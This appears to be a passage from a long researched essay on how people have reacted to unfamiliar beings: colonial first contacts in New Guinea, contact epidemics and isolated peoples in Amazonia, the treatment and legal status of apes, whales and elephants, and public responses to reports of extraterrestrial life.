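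The title comes from an elder of the Etoro, who live on a forested plateau north of the Rentoul River. He said that when the strangers came out of the trees in clothes, they looked like people in a dream, so the Etoro took them for spirits who had come into the open. Hides offered presents, and the more he pressed them, the more alarmed people became. They believed that accepting a gift would put them under an obligation to the spirits, which would join two worlds that had to stay apart, and everyone might die. Soon afterwards, according to Dwyer and Minnegal's *Taim Bipo* (2020), two Etoro men ambushed the patrol and the police shot one of them dead. The Etoro thought the killing confirmed their view of the visitors.

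Further on, the patrol ignored keep-out signs. It gave beads to an old woman, whose relatives were horrified when she brought them home. They later found cloth, axes and machetes hanging from the rafters of their houses and left them untouched. The World Rainforest Movement tells this story, but in Dwyer and Minnegal's short history Hides met nobody else on the plateau after the ambush, so the details may not be reliable.

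The patrol had carried food for one month but was out for more than five. By the time it reached the Wola, in the mountains to the east, its members were hungry and nervous. Fighting broke out in a narrow pass, and the patrol killed or wounded more than fourteen people with rifles and revolvers. The officers then sent police to a nearby settlement for food. Tensgay, a Wola woman, remembered the police breaking open the house where she was sheltering, butchering the pigs and then firing inside. The police hit six people, including her.

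Hides's men shot at least 32 people during the journey. A newspaper article from that July, *In Wild Papua*, reported that the patrol had suffered no casualties and that it was not known how many of its attackers had been killed or wounded.

### Why neighbours reacted differently

People in Goroka and the Etoro both decided the strangers were spirits, but responded in opposite ways. In Goroka, some thought the carriers were relatives who had come home. Men from one clan escorted Leahy and Dwyer to the boundary and called to their neighbours to welcome the spirits. The Etoro thought any exchange with spirits was dangerous. It is therefore hard to predict how people who take newcomers for supernatural beings will act without also knowing how they think such beings should be treated.

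Practical matters were at least as important. Hides had brought steel to trade but met people who did not want it, and some of those he asked for food were short of food themselves. The Leahys had an airstrip, so they could offer shells. Hides also didn't know who was at war with whom. He often arrived from the direction of a group's enemies, which was enough to make them suspicious.

The newcomers' behaviour also made a difference. The Kewa, the last of the peoples to suffer heavily, received the patrol hospitably. But Hides was by then ill, starving and expecting treachery, and his men killed seven or eight Kewa. Another patrol crossed much of the same country the next year and killed no one, though this may be partly because people had heard about rifles and were more careful. But Dwyer and Minnegal describe a similarly peaceful meeting in 1940 with the Bedamuni, who lived further west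 and whom Hides had barely met. When fifty men with bows blocked the path, the patrol officer Claude Champion told his party to sit down, smoke and wait, and the bowmen became friendly.

People who spoke the same language did not always react the same way either. When a patrol visited the Bedamuni in 1953, some made friends and traded with its members. Others blocked paths with broken bushes to steer the patrol away, and the people in one longhouse barricaded themselves inside.

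### Explaining the newcomers' wealth

After New Guineans accepted that Europeans were human, they still had to explain why Europeans had so many goods and never seemed to make any. People on the coast saw ships unload cargo but had never seen a factory. The anthropologist Peter Lawrence studied movements around Madang, on the coast where Mikloucho-Maclay had landed. Followers of these movements believed that gods or ancestors made the goods, and that Europeans either had learned the rituals for obtaining them or were intercepting what the ancestors had sent. Prophets elsewhere told people to build wharves or airstrips to receive the cargo.

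Outsiders called these movements "cargo cults". Lamont Lindstrom traced the term to a 1945 settlers' magazine, which used it to warn of what happened when colonists gave New Guineans religious teaching and better treatment. Nancy McDowell argued that cargo cults are not a distinct kind of movement, because the label groups together religious revivals, tax protests and early nationalist politics. The name also suggests that followers only wanted goods, when many wanted equality with Europeans, who took their labour and would not eat with them.

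Highlanders later tried business as well. In the Nebilyer Valley, near Mount Hagen, a Ganiga leader called Tumul sold land cheaply to Joe Leahy, Michael's unacknowledged son by a highland woman. Joe grew rich on coffee. The Ganiga said they had given up the land because his knowledge of business was supposed to make them rich too, but he said he had never promised anything. They saw the sale as the start of a relationship with continuing obligations, while he thought it had settled the matter.

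### How far to trust the memories

Testimony is most convincing on violence, because the two sides largely agree. Daniel Leahy admitted on film that he and his brothers had killed people, and highlanders pointed out where the bodies had fallen. Official records of violence are often less reliable. In *A Measure of Violence*, Bonnemère and Lemonnier compared about thirty patrol reports with the memories of the Ankave, a people of fewer than a thousand in the mountains southeast of Goroka, and found that the reports consistently played down the violence. By matching the reports to the memories, they could also date events that the Ankave could only place in order.

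Interviews from the 1970s and 1980s are less reliable evidence of what people believed in 1930. By then the witnesses had lived alongside missionaries for decades and knew that the strangers had been men. They had also told the story many times, and stories about mistaking a prospector for a ghost tend to become more entertaining with retelling. Munster warned that elders often spoke as performers and that some made themselves the hero.

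Soon after reaching the Mount Hagen area in 1934, an American missionary called Brother Eugene wrote to a friend that some people took his party for white gods and others for ghosts or evil spirits. The Evening Post's *Stone Age Natives* (1935) quoted the letter after he had died from a spear wound received in the same district. He could hardly have understood what people were saying, and Europeans liked to think that people took them for gods. Still, his letter shows that the talk of spirits dates from the time of contact, and that highlanders did not make it up for a film crew fifty years later.

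By the time of the interviews, the leaders who had decided whether to trade or fight were also dead, and most of the surviving witnesses had been children or young adults at contact. When Bonnemère and Lemonnier began asking the Ankave about a patrol that had come through in the late 1930s, about six people who had seen it were still alive, and only three of them talked about it. Written records also have gaps. Minnegal and Dwyer found that later officers working east of the Strickland never mentioned a 1938 patrol, although its leader had described a society noticeably different from the one those officers took to be traditional.

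Educated people with no reason to lie also misremember. Australian Screen says Leahy's film came to Anderson in seven cans, while Smithsonian magazine says eleven.

### Deaths after contact in Amazonia

In Amazonia, first contacts have continued into this century, and disease has generally killed far more people than guns. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the epidemics. In the median epidemic, 32 people out of 180 died within a year, or 18%. The mean death rate was 25%, and the highest was 97%.

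These death rates are for single epidemics, and newly contacted societies usually had several. In societies for which Walker and colleagues had more than one record, outbreaks averaged about seven years apart. Three epidemics that each killed a quarter of the people would leave 42% of the original population, not counting births. Le Tourneau and Milliken (2020) report in *COVID-19, isolated Indigenous peoples, and the history of the Amazon* that more than half of the Yanomami died of infectious diseases after contact with Brazilian society in the 1970s.

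Small, isolated groups are vulnerable because measles and influenza die out in them. By the time such a disease returns, hardly anyone is immune, so people of all ages fall ill together and nobody is well enough to fetch food or nurse the others. Some researchers think that low genetic diversity also makes Amazonians more susceptible. Walker and colleagues could not test this, but death rates fell too quickly for genes to be the whole explanation. Their statistical model amounts to

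death rate ≈ 0.24 × e^(−0.031*s* − 0.016*y*)

where *s* is the number of years since a society's first peaceful contact and *y* is the number of years after 1963. A society contacted in 1963 could therefore expect to lose 24% of its people in an epidemic that year, and one contacted in 2015 about 10%. For any one society both *s* and *y* go up by one each year, so the expected rate halves roughly every 15 years.

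Individual epidemics varied widely around this trend. The data include only four outbreaks after 2000, all with death rates under 5%, and two of those were hepatitis, which rarely has a high death rate. The sample leaves out contacts that caused no epidemic and groups that died out before anyone could count them. These omissions bias the average in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

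Medical care seems to greatly reduce deaths after contact. Kim Hill, one of the three researchers, was in Paraguay soon after a band of 25 Ache made contact in 1978. Missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics when infections turned into pneumonia, and only one person died. But the care has to continue. Missionaries in Peru took good care of the Yora for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks.

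### Peoples who choose isolation

More than fifty societies in Amazonia still avoid sustained contact. Calling them "uncontacted" is misleading, because many know about outsiders and have good reason to keep away. Some descend from people who fled rubber traders, who enslaved and killed Indigenous people around 1900.

Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, used to send expeditions to attract isolated groups with presents. So many people died after these contacts that FUNAI changed its policy in 1987. It now tries to protect the groups' land and leave them alone, unless they seek contact or face an emergency. In June 2014 a group now called the Xinane came out of the forest near a village in western Brazil and took clothes and metal tools. According to the Pulitzer Center, they were coughing within a day or so, and a doctor did not arrive until six days later. The virus was mild and they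 recovered. In February 2025 a young man from another isolated group walked into a riverside settlement on the Purus River and went back to the forest within a day.

Walker and Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that leaving isolated peoples alone would not work as a long-term policy. They expected loggers, miners and drug traffickers to reach these peoples anyway, without doctors, so they wanted governments to plan contacts and have medical teams ready to stay. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples' right to refuse contact, objected that outsiders had no right to make that decision for them. Hill's own experience supports his case for medical teams but also shows the risk of depending on them, since the Yora died when their carers took a holiday. A government that cannot keep loggers out of a forest will probably struggle to keep a clinic open there for ten years. A government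 that leaves people alone can also change its policy later, whereas it cannot undo a contact.

India has a similar policy for the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. In 1880 a British officer took six of them to the colonial capital, where the two adults fell ill and died. He sent the four children back with presents. From the 1960s Indian anthropologists left coconuts on the beach, and in 1991 some islanders waded out and took coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government ended the visits a few years later. The law forbids anyone to land on the island or sail close to it, and officials watch from a distance.

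In 2018 the Sentinelese killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed on their island, and India did not try to punish them. In March 2025 Indian police arrested another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, who had spent a few minutes on the beach and left a coconut and a can of cola. Nobody outside the island is known to speak the islanders' language, so no one has been able to ask them why they took the coconuts in 1991 or what they thought the visitors were.

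## How people have treated apes, whales and elephants

Unlike the Sentinelese, who can shoot arrows at visitors, apes, whales and elephants have almost no means of resisting humans. All of them are intelligent by the looser standard, and scientists know far more about their abilities than they did a century ago. Their history is therefore a good test of how far evidence of intelligence changes people's behaviour when nothing forces them to change it.

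### Whether apes were people

In 1698 the London physician Edward Tyson examined a sick young chimpanzee from Angola. According to UCLA's *The Anatomy of a Pygmie, 1699*, he could not save it and dissected it after it died. His *Orang-Outang, sive Homo Sylvestris*, published a year later, compared its body with those of a man, an ape and a monkey. (Europeans then used "orang-outang", from the Malay for "person of the forest", for any large ape.) Tyson counted 48 features in which the animal was closer to humans than to apes and monkeys, and 34 in which it was closer to apes and monkeys. He placed it between ape and man in the chain of creation, but considered it "wholly a Brute".

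Tyson had the most trouble explaining the brain and voice box, which looked almost human even though the animal did not talk. He concluded that speech and reason must come from something higher than the organs. *Dissecting the ‘Chain of Creation’* (Shells and Pebbles, 2014) describes the result as a narrower definition of "human" and a broader one of "brute", meaning an animal without a rational soul. Tyson had responded to evidence of likeness by basing the distinction on something else, much as Sepúlveda had done with Mexican cities.

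The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus put humans in the same order as apes and monkeys in 1735, and in 1758 he named the order Primates. He told a colleague in 1747 that he knew of no feature that would let a naturalist put humans and apes in separate genera, but that calling man an ape would turn the theologians against him. He also listed a second living human species, *Homo troglodytes*, based on travellers' tales that seem to have confused apes with people who had albinism.

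In the 1770s the Scottish judge James Burnett, Lord Monboddo, argued that orang-outangs were humans who had not yet learned to speak. He thought that people had invented language, so all humans had once lived without it, and a creature that lacked it could still be human. The argument was reasonable, but his evidence was poor. He relied on reports that apes built huts, fought with sticks and felt shame.

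Monboddo counted apes as human, but in 1778 he voted against freeing Joseph Knight, whom a Scottish planter had bought in Jamaica when Knight was a boy. Monboddo was one of four judges in the minority, and the court ruled that Knight was not a slave in Scotland. Edward Long, a slaveholder in Jamaica, had used the supposed humanity of orang-outangs to argue that Africans were close to apes, a conclusion that clearly served his interests.

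### Apes that learned signs

Monboddo thought an ape might talk if someone taught it patiently enough. In the late 1940s the American psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee named Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. From 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner instead taught signs from American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned about 130. She once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a compound word, while sceptics thought she might have been naming two things she saw.

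Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to settle whether apes could learn language with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky. Nim learned 125 signs, and Terrace's team recorded more than 19,000 combinations of them. At first Terrace thought he saw grammar in these combinations, but when he studied the videotapes he found that nearly nine in ten of Nim's utterances followed something a teacher had just signed, and that many repeated it. Unlike a child's, Nim's combinations did not grow longer with age. The longest, at 16 signs, was a repetitive request for an orange. In 1979 Terrace announced that he had found no evidence of sentences. Other researchers objected that Nim had been taught by about sixty people, often in a small bare room, but money for such projects became scarce.

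Later work with a bonobo named Kanzi restored part of the case for ape language. Kanzi learned to use printed symbols by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team then gave him 660 spoken requests, most of them unusual, and he carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Critics replied that he could have guessed the meaning of many from the main words alone. Apes can evidently learn symbols, use them to ask for things and understand a good deal of speech, but nobody has shown that they build sentences as children do.

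Signing did help a few apes. In 1982 the Oklahoma institute that owned Nim sold him to a New York laboratory that tested hepatitis vaccines. Reporters wrote about him, a lawyer threatened to sue, and the laboratory soon let him go. Most of the chimpanzees sold with him were unknown to the public and stayed at the laboratory.

Another signing chimpanzee, Bruno, was less fortunate. Justice Elizabeth Welch retold his story in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). The researcher Mark Bodamer visited Bruno, who was caged at a biomedical facility, and asked his name in signs. Bruno signed "KEY OUT". Bodamer signed back that he was sorry but couldn't, and Bruno walked to the back of the cage. The story is one man's recollection, which lawyers for other chimpanzees chose because it is moving. But a chimpanzee can ask to leave a cage without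 using grammar, and Bruno's request seems to have been clear.

### The end of chimpanzee experiments

In 1986 the US National Institutes of Health began breeding chimpanzees for AIDS research. The animals caught the virus but rarely became ill, so the agency soon had hundreds it did not need, which could live for fifty years. It stopped breeding them in 1995. An expert panel advised against killing the surplus animals, a protection that laboratories did not give to monkeys. In 2000 Congress set up a system of sanctuaries for the chimpanzees.

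The NIH stopped using chimpanzees in research after a dispute in 2010, when it planned to send 186 chimpanzees in New Mexico back into research. Members of Congress and the public objected, and the agency asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, whether science still needed chimpanzees. The institute concluded in 2011 that most research did not need them, because researchers could use cell cultures, other animals or human volunteers. In 2013 the NIH decided to retire all but fifty of its chimpanzees, which it kept in reserve for future research. By 2015 it had received one application to use those fifty, which had been withdrawn, and it decided to retire them too.

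Evidence about chimpanzees' minds helped persuade the panel to spare the surplus animals, and the institute held that using chimpanzees required a stronger justification because of their closeness to humans. But the government asked whether the experiments were necessary, and it stopped them when very few scientists still wanted to do them. Macaques are also clever and social, but scientists had no ready substitute for them. American laboratories used about 75,000 monkeys in 2017, a record at the time.

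### The whaling moratorium

Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. The International Whaling Commission, which governments founded in 1946 partly to keep the industry supplied, set limits too high to protect the largest species. In the early 1960s whalers killed about 80,000 whales a year. By the early 1980s far fewer whales were left, and manufacturers had replaced whale oil with vegetable oils and petroleum products.

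Public feeling changed during those years. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released an album of humpback whale songs that sold more than 100,000 copies, and campaigners made whales a symbol of the environmental movement. Countries that did not hunt whales joined the commission, and in 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The decision refers to whale stocks and does not mention whales' minds, although two years earlier the commission had sponsored a meeting on whale intelligence and the ethics of killing whales.

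The end of whaling in Australia shows how hard it is to separate the influence of concern about whales' intelligence from that of economics. In 1978, a government inquiry recommended that the country give up whaling, partly because whales might be highly intelligent. But the last Australian whaling company had already announced that it would close because it was losing money.

Economics is a weaker explanation of why the moratorium lasted. By the early 1990s the commission's scientists had worked out a method for setting safe catches, and some stocks of minke whales looked large enough to hunt. The commission accepted the method but kept the ban. Several governments whose citizens no longer earned a living from whaling said openly that they opposed it on moral grounds. Norway and Japan had the same evidence about whales but still had whalers, and they resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and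 2019 respectively.

### Elephants and chimpanzees in court

Since 2013 an American organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has asked courts to free chimpanzees and elephants under *habeas corpus*, a procedure that makes a captor justify a detention to a judge. Only a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold legal rights, can use it. Companies are legal persons, but most animals are not.

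A court in Mendoza, Argentina, granted such a request in 2016 for Cecilia, a chimpanzee of about thirty who lived in the city's zoo. Her lawyers cited the intelligence and sentience of chimpanzees, and the court declared her a subject of non-human rights, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Argentina court case*. The judge, María Alejandra Mauricio, wrote that she was not giving apes the rights of humans. She meant that they have their own rights, including a life in surroundings that suit their species. She ordered the zoo to send Cecilia to a sanctuary, according to the case summary on animallaw.info. Newspapers reported in 2014 that judges in an earlier Argentine case had recognised an orangutan as a "non-human person", but Mountain (2014), in *Copy of Argentine Court Ruling* on the Nonhuman Rights Project's website, wrote that it was unclear what the judges had decided.

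American courts, by contrast, have refused to extend habeas corpus to animals. The best-known case concerned Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who in 2005 had used a mirror to find a mark on her own head, a common test of self-recognition. New York's highest court ruled against her by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) accepted that elephants are intelligent and self-aware, but held that this made no difference. She wrote that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", that animals cannot take on legal duties, and that Happy's lawyers wanted only to move her from one enclosure to another. She also warned that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact", since farmers, pet owners and laboratories might have to defend themselves in court.

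Judge Rowan Wilson opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo had exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people while the law still classed them as property, so ownership alone could not defeat a petition. He thought the argument about duties confused who can confer rights with who can hold them, since humans often give rights to animals that cannot give rights to humans. The majority called his comparison with enslaved people "odious" and asked where he would draw the line, since dogs, pigs and cows are intelligent too. Wilson had no precise answer, but he wanted judges to weigh each animal's interest in liberty against the reasons for confining it.

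In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously against five elderly elephants. It relied mainly on the word "person" in the state's habeas corpus law, which it read as excluding animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated". The trial judge, assuming the evidence presented for the elephants was true, had agreed that the animals would be better off in a sanctuary.

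The Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) rejected a claim on behalf of seven chimpanzees that October, and the state's supreme court refused to hear an appeal in July 2026. The appeals judges reasoned that animals do not belong to the political community because they cannot give up some liberty in exchange for the protection of the law. Justice Welch, who wrote the only dissenting opinion in the supreme court, replied that the same reasoning would exclude infants and many people with disabilities. She also objected to the judges' use of William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century jurist who had derived ownership of animals from God's grant of "dominion" in Genesis. She noted that the American government had used the same concept to justify conquering Native American nations.

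Two more cases reached appeal courts in the autumn of 2026. Kunselman (2026) wrote in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ" (habeas corpus), and her court left any change to the legislature. On 9 November the Supreme Court of Hawaii heard the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants kept in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo. Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, reports that their lawyer asked only for a hearing on whether they could go free. Fahey (2026) supported them in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*. He was on New York's highest court in 2018 when it declined to hear the cases of two chimpanzees, and wrote then that a chimpanzee is not merely a thing.

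The zoos have disputed claims about how well they care for their animals, but the judges mostly did not question the animals' abilities. Better evidence of intelligence would therefore not have changed these rulings. The majority in Happy's case was unusually frank about the consequences of ruling the other way.

### Why people discount animal minds

Psychologists have studied how people's use of animals affects their view of animals' minds. In 2010 Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave 108 people either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them about animals. The beef eaters felt obliged to show concern for fewer species and gave a cow lower moral status, which is the degree to which its interests matter for their own sake. Eating beef had only an indirect effect on how much they thought a cow could suffer.

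A year later Boyka Bratanova, working with Loughnan and Bastian, told 80 people about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer. Classing the animal as food was enough to produce this effect, whether it had died naturally or a human had killed it.

Jared Piazza and Loughnan then tested how people respond to evidence that an animal is intelligent. When participants read that a tapir or an imaginary animal was clever, they gave it higher moral standing. The same information about pigs had no effect, although other participants predicted that it would. These experiments used questionnaires, answered mostly by Westerners, and the first two were small. But their results fit the history of macaques and Norwegian whaling, in which people who still had a use for an animal gave less weight to its abilities.

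People favour their own species even when they have no use for the other one, so habit and appetite don't fully explain how they treat animals. Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 2,217 people in six studies to choose between helping humans and helping animals. Most chose the humans even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental abilities. Participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental abilities, but ability mattered more for animals than for humans. Many also thought that members of any species should put their own species first. They might expect intelligent newcomers to favour their own kind, and might not blame them for it.

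This preference seems to grow with age. Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues asked 622 children and adults to choose between saving humans and saving animals. Most of the children, aged five to nine, would have saved ten pigs over one human, whereas most adults would have saved one human over a hundred pigs. Adults may have learned the preference from the people around them, in which case it could differ between societies and change over time.

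### Newcomers who could argue back

Newcomers of human ability could bargain, threaten and argue, which apes, whales and elephants cannot do. This difference is a serious objection to using our treatment of these animals as a precedent. The Michigan judges made a similar point when they quoted the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that no one can make a covenant with beasts because they do not understand our speech. Newcomers who could speak, make promises and keep them would meet Hobbes's condition.

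Newly arrived intelligent species would still fail the New York majority's test, which depends on being human. Colorado's legislature would have to include them explicitly, and it might choose to exclude them, as Utah has done with AI. Law alone would not force either choice. Legislatures made companies legal persons because this was useful to the companies' owners.

Newcomers who could speak would avoid one practical obstacle that animals face in court. The trial judge in Colorado ruled that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. Newcomers could choose their own lawyers and testify about what they wanted, as Native Americans did in Spanish courts. Unlike whales, they could also point out mistakes people made about them.

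The power to threaten people might help new intelligent species less. Most people who admire elephants live in cities, far from any wild herd. In India, elephants kill several hundred people a year, and farmers whose crops they trample sometimes poison or electrocute them. People who feared an intelligent newcomer might negotiate with it, but they might also try to attack first.

Bargaining requires something the other side wants and cannot simply take. The Tlaxcalans had an army to offer Cortés, while Bruno could ask for the key but had nothing to trade for it. Newcomers who depended on humans for food, shelter or power could be in a position like Bruno's, however well they argued, unless they could refuse to work or find human allies who needed them.

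## How the public reacted to reports of extraterrestrial life

People have several times believed that visitors from another planet had landed on Earth, or that astronomers had found life elsewhere. These cases show how large numbers of people reacted to such news, and journalists and pollsters recorded much of the reaction at the time. They cannot show how a relationship with newcomers would develop, because nobody had arrived.

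### The Moon hoax of 1835

On 25 August 1835 the New York *Sun*, a penny newspaper, began a series of six articles that falsely credited John Herschel, a famous British astronomer then observing from South Africa, with discovering life on the Moon. The articles described an enormous telescope, then forests, horned goats and two-legged beavers on the Moon, and finally furry people with wings. Richard Adams Locke, who worked for the paper, had invented the discoveries. He later said he had been making fun of religious writers who were sure that the Moon had inhabitants.

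The *Sun* soon claimed to sell more than 19,000 copies a day, more than any other newspaper in the world, and its rivals reprinted the story. Edgar Allan Poe, who had published his own tale of a trip to the Moon that summer, later wrote that not one person in ten had doubted it. His figure was only an impression, and the rival *Herald* called the story a hoax within days. The English writer Harriet Martineau, then touring America, heard of a clergyman who had warned his congregation that he might ask them to pay for Bibles for the people of the Moon.

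Readers seem to have been curious and amused, and hardly anyone was afraid. The winged people were said to be 240,000 miles away and had no way to reach Earth. When the truth came out, most readers took it as a good joke, and the *Sun* kept its new customers.

Later reports about Mars got a similar reception, sometimes with more scepticism. *Temporal rhythms of uncertainty* (2026) examines how Australian colonial newspapers handled them. In 1892 a striking report attributed to the American astronomer William Pickering appeared alongside criticism from local observers. Two years later, local astronomers disputed a blunt account of another American's work before a fuller, more cautious version reached Australia.

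### The 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast

On 30 October 1938 the American radio network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. Welles moved the landing to New Jersey and told much of the story through fake news bulletins. The next day, newspapers reported terror across the country.

The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril wrote the standard account of the 1938 *War of the Worlds* radio play, *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that at least six million people heard the play and that 1.7 million of them took it for news. Time's *Radio*, a report on the book, put the number frightened at 1.2 million. Cantril relied on a national poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast and on interviews with 135 people, most of whom his team had chosen because the play had upset them. These interviews can help explain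 why listeners were frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many were.

Some frightened listeners tried to check the story and drew the wrong conclusion. Live Science's *Voice of Reason* quotes a student who tried to telephone his girlfriend in Poughkeepsie, found the lines busy and took this as confirmation. He then set off by car to rescue her. A few of Cantril's interviewees thought the Germans were attacking with gas, rather than the Martians invading. The Munich crisis had brought Europe close to war a month earlier.

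The media historians Pooley and Socolow have since challenged the idea of a mass panic. Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, reconstructed a bitter dispute between Cantril and a colleague over who deserved credit for the book. In a *Slate* article that year, quoted by Poynter, they called the supposed panic "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable". They argued that newspapers had exaggerated it because they saw radio as a threat. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, drew on newer research by the historian A. Brad Schwartz and others to conclude that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 Americans were frightened enough to run outside.

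According to the Library of Congress (2016), a telephone survey of 5,000 households on the night of the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast found that only about 2% had tuned in to the play, which aired opposite a very popular comedy show on another network.

Most of the people who described the audience had something to gain. Newspapers wanted to make radio look irresponsible, and CBS wanted to avoid regulation. Snopes quotes Frank Stanton as saying that those who heard the play regarded it as a prank, but as a CBS executive he had reason to say so. The telephone survey is more trustworthy because the callers conducted it before anyone knew there would be a scandal. However, it reached only homes with telephones and may have missed people who switched stations partway through.

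Many people could have been frightened even though the audience was small. Two per cent of 130 million Americans is 2.6 million. If a fifth of them were frightened, the proportion in Cantril's figures, that is about half a million people. The actual number was probably lower, because his poll followed weeks of stories about panic and his total includes people whom the play had only disturbed. The early reports of suicides and fatal stampedes were false. The play probably frightened many thousands of people for a short time, and very few of them did more than make telephone calls.

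### The Quito riot of 1949

On 12 February 1949 a station in Quito, Ecuador, broadcast its own Spanish version of *The War of the Worlds*. Announcers interrupted a music programme to report that attackers had destroyed a town to the south and that a deadly cloud was moving towards the city. Actors imitated government officials. People ran into the streets, some in their nightclothes, and police and soldiers left the city to meet the invaders.

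When the station's staff realised what was happening, they told listeners it was only a play. A crowd then stoned the building, which also housed the newspaper *El Comercio*, and set it on fire with people inside. Reports of the death toll range from six to about twenty.

While people in Quito believed that Martians were coming, they fled, prayed or looked for their families. They turned violent, and killed people, only after the announcement revealed that they had been deceived. The riot is therefore poor evidence of how people would treat extraterrestrials, though it shows how dangerous it can be to deceive a frightened public. It is also much less well documented than the 1938 broadcast. Nobody surveyed the listeners, and much of the evidence comes from newspaper reports and later retellings.

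### The first pulsar

In late November 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, recorded radio pulses about 1.3 seconds apart from a fixed point in the sky. No known object behaved like this. Her colleagues nicknamed the source "LGM", for "little green men". Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, used letters, articles and later recollections to work out how seriously they considered an alien origin.

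For about three weeks that winter, Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, thought the signal might be artificial. He expected any senders to live on a planet, whose orbit would make the pulses arrive slightly closer together as it moved towards Earth and slightly further apart as it moved away. His measurements showed no such change. Bell also found a second source, and two civilisations were unlikely to have chosen the same unusual way to signal to the same planet. By early January the group had dropped the idea. The sources were pulsars, which are spinning neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars).

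On 21 December Hewish had discussed with Martin Ryle, the head of the group, what to do if the signal turned out to be artificial. They considered handing the matter to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. According to Hewish, Ryle suggested, half joking, burning the records, because people would want to reply and might provoke an invasion. Bell went home annoyed that "some silly lot of little green men had to choose my aerial" while she was trying to finish her PhD.

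Bell Burnell, as she is now called, disputes this account. She says the little green men were always a joke and does not remember any talk of keeping the signal secret. Penny prefers Hewish's version because both men wrote about the possibility in 1968, and Bell's own thesis from that year says the group had not ruled it out. Ryle also repeated the idea of burning the records in a 1971 talk. The two leaders probably took the possibility seriously for a while without telling everyone else.

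The public heard about the signal in February 1968, when the group published its discovery and suggested a natural explanation. Reporters emphasized the little green men, and the *Daily Mail* quoted Hewish on its front page as saying, "We still cannot rule out that possibility." Penny found little sign that the news upset people, and he thinks the episode supports the view that the public would respond reasonably to a real detection. It is only weak evidence for that view, since most readers learned that the signal might have been artificial at the same time as they learned that it probably wasn't.

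### A meteorite, a planet and a comet

In August 1996 David McKay of NASA and his colleagues announced possible traces of ancient microbes in ALH 84001, a meteorite from Mars found in Antarctica. It contained organic molecules, magnetic crystals like those some bacteria make, and tiny shapes that resembled fossils. President Bill Clinton spoke about the announcement outside the White House. People were mostly excited, and *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* connects the claim with a peak in public interest that accompanied the founding of NASA's astrobiology institute in 1998. Most specialists now think chemistry without life can explain all the evidence.

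The next major claim concerned K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away. When it passes in front of its star, each gas in its atmosphere absorbs particular wavelengths of the starlight. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas. On Earth, living things produce nearly all dimethyl sulfide. Random noise would produce a pattern as strong as the reported one about three times in a thousand (a significance of three sigma).

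Other astronomers soon questioned the result. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) reanalysed all the planet's spectra from the James Webb Space Telescope and found too little evidence for either gas. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, showed that the apparent signal depended on how researchers grouped neighbouring wavelengths. With the grouping they considered most reliable, 87.5% of their model fits did not favour either gas. They also noted that astronomers have found dimethyl sulfide (DMS) in a comet, so it is not a sure sign of life.

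The claim that K2-18b showed signs of life made headlines around the world. *The atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2026) mentions "a broad public interest", and apparently there was no alarm. In 2026 there was still no good evidence of life on the planet. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) offers an explanation of the spectrum that does not require dimethyl sulfide. Some researchers still argue that the planet has an ocean (*A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional*, 2026), but an ocean would not show that the planet has life.

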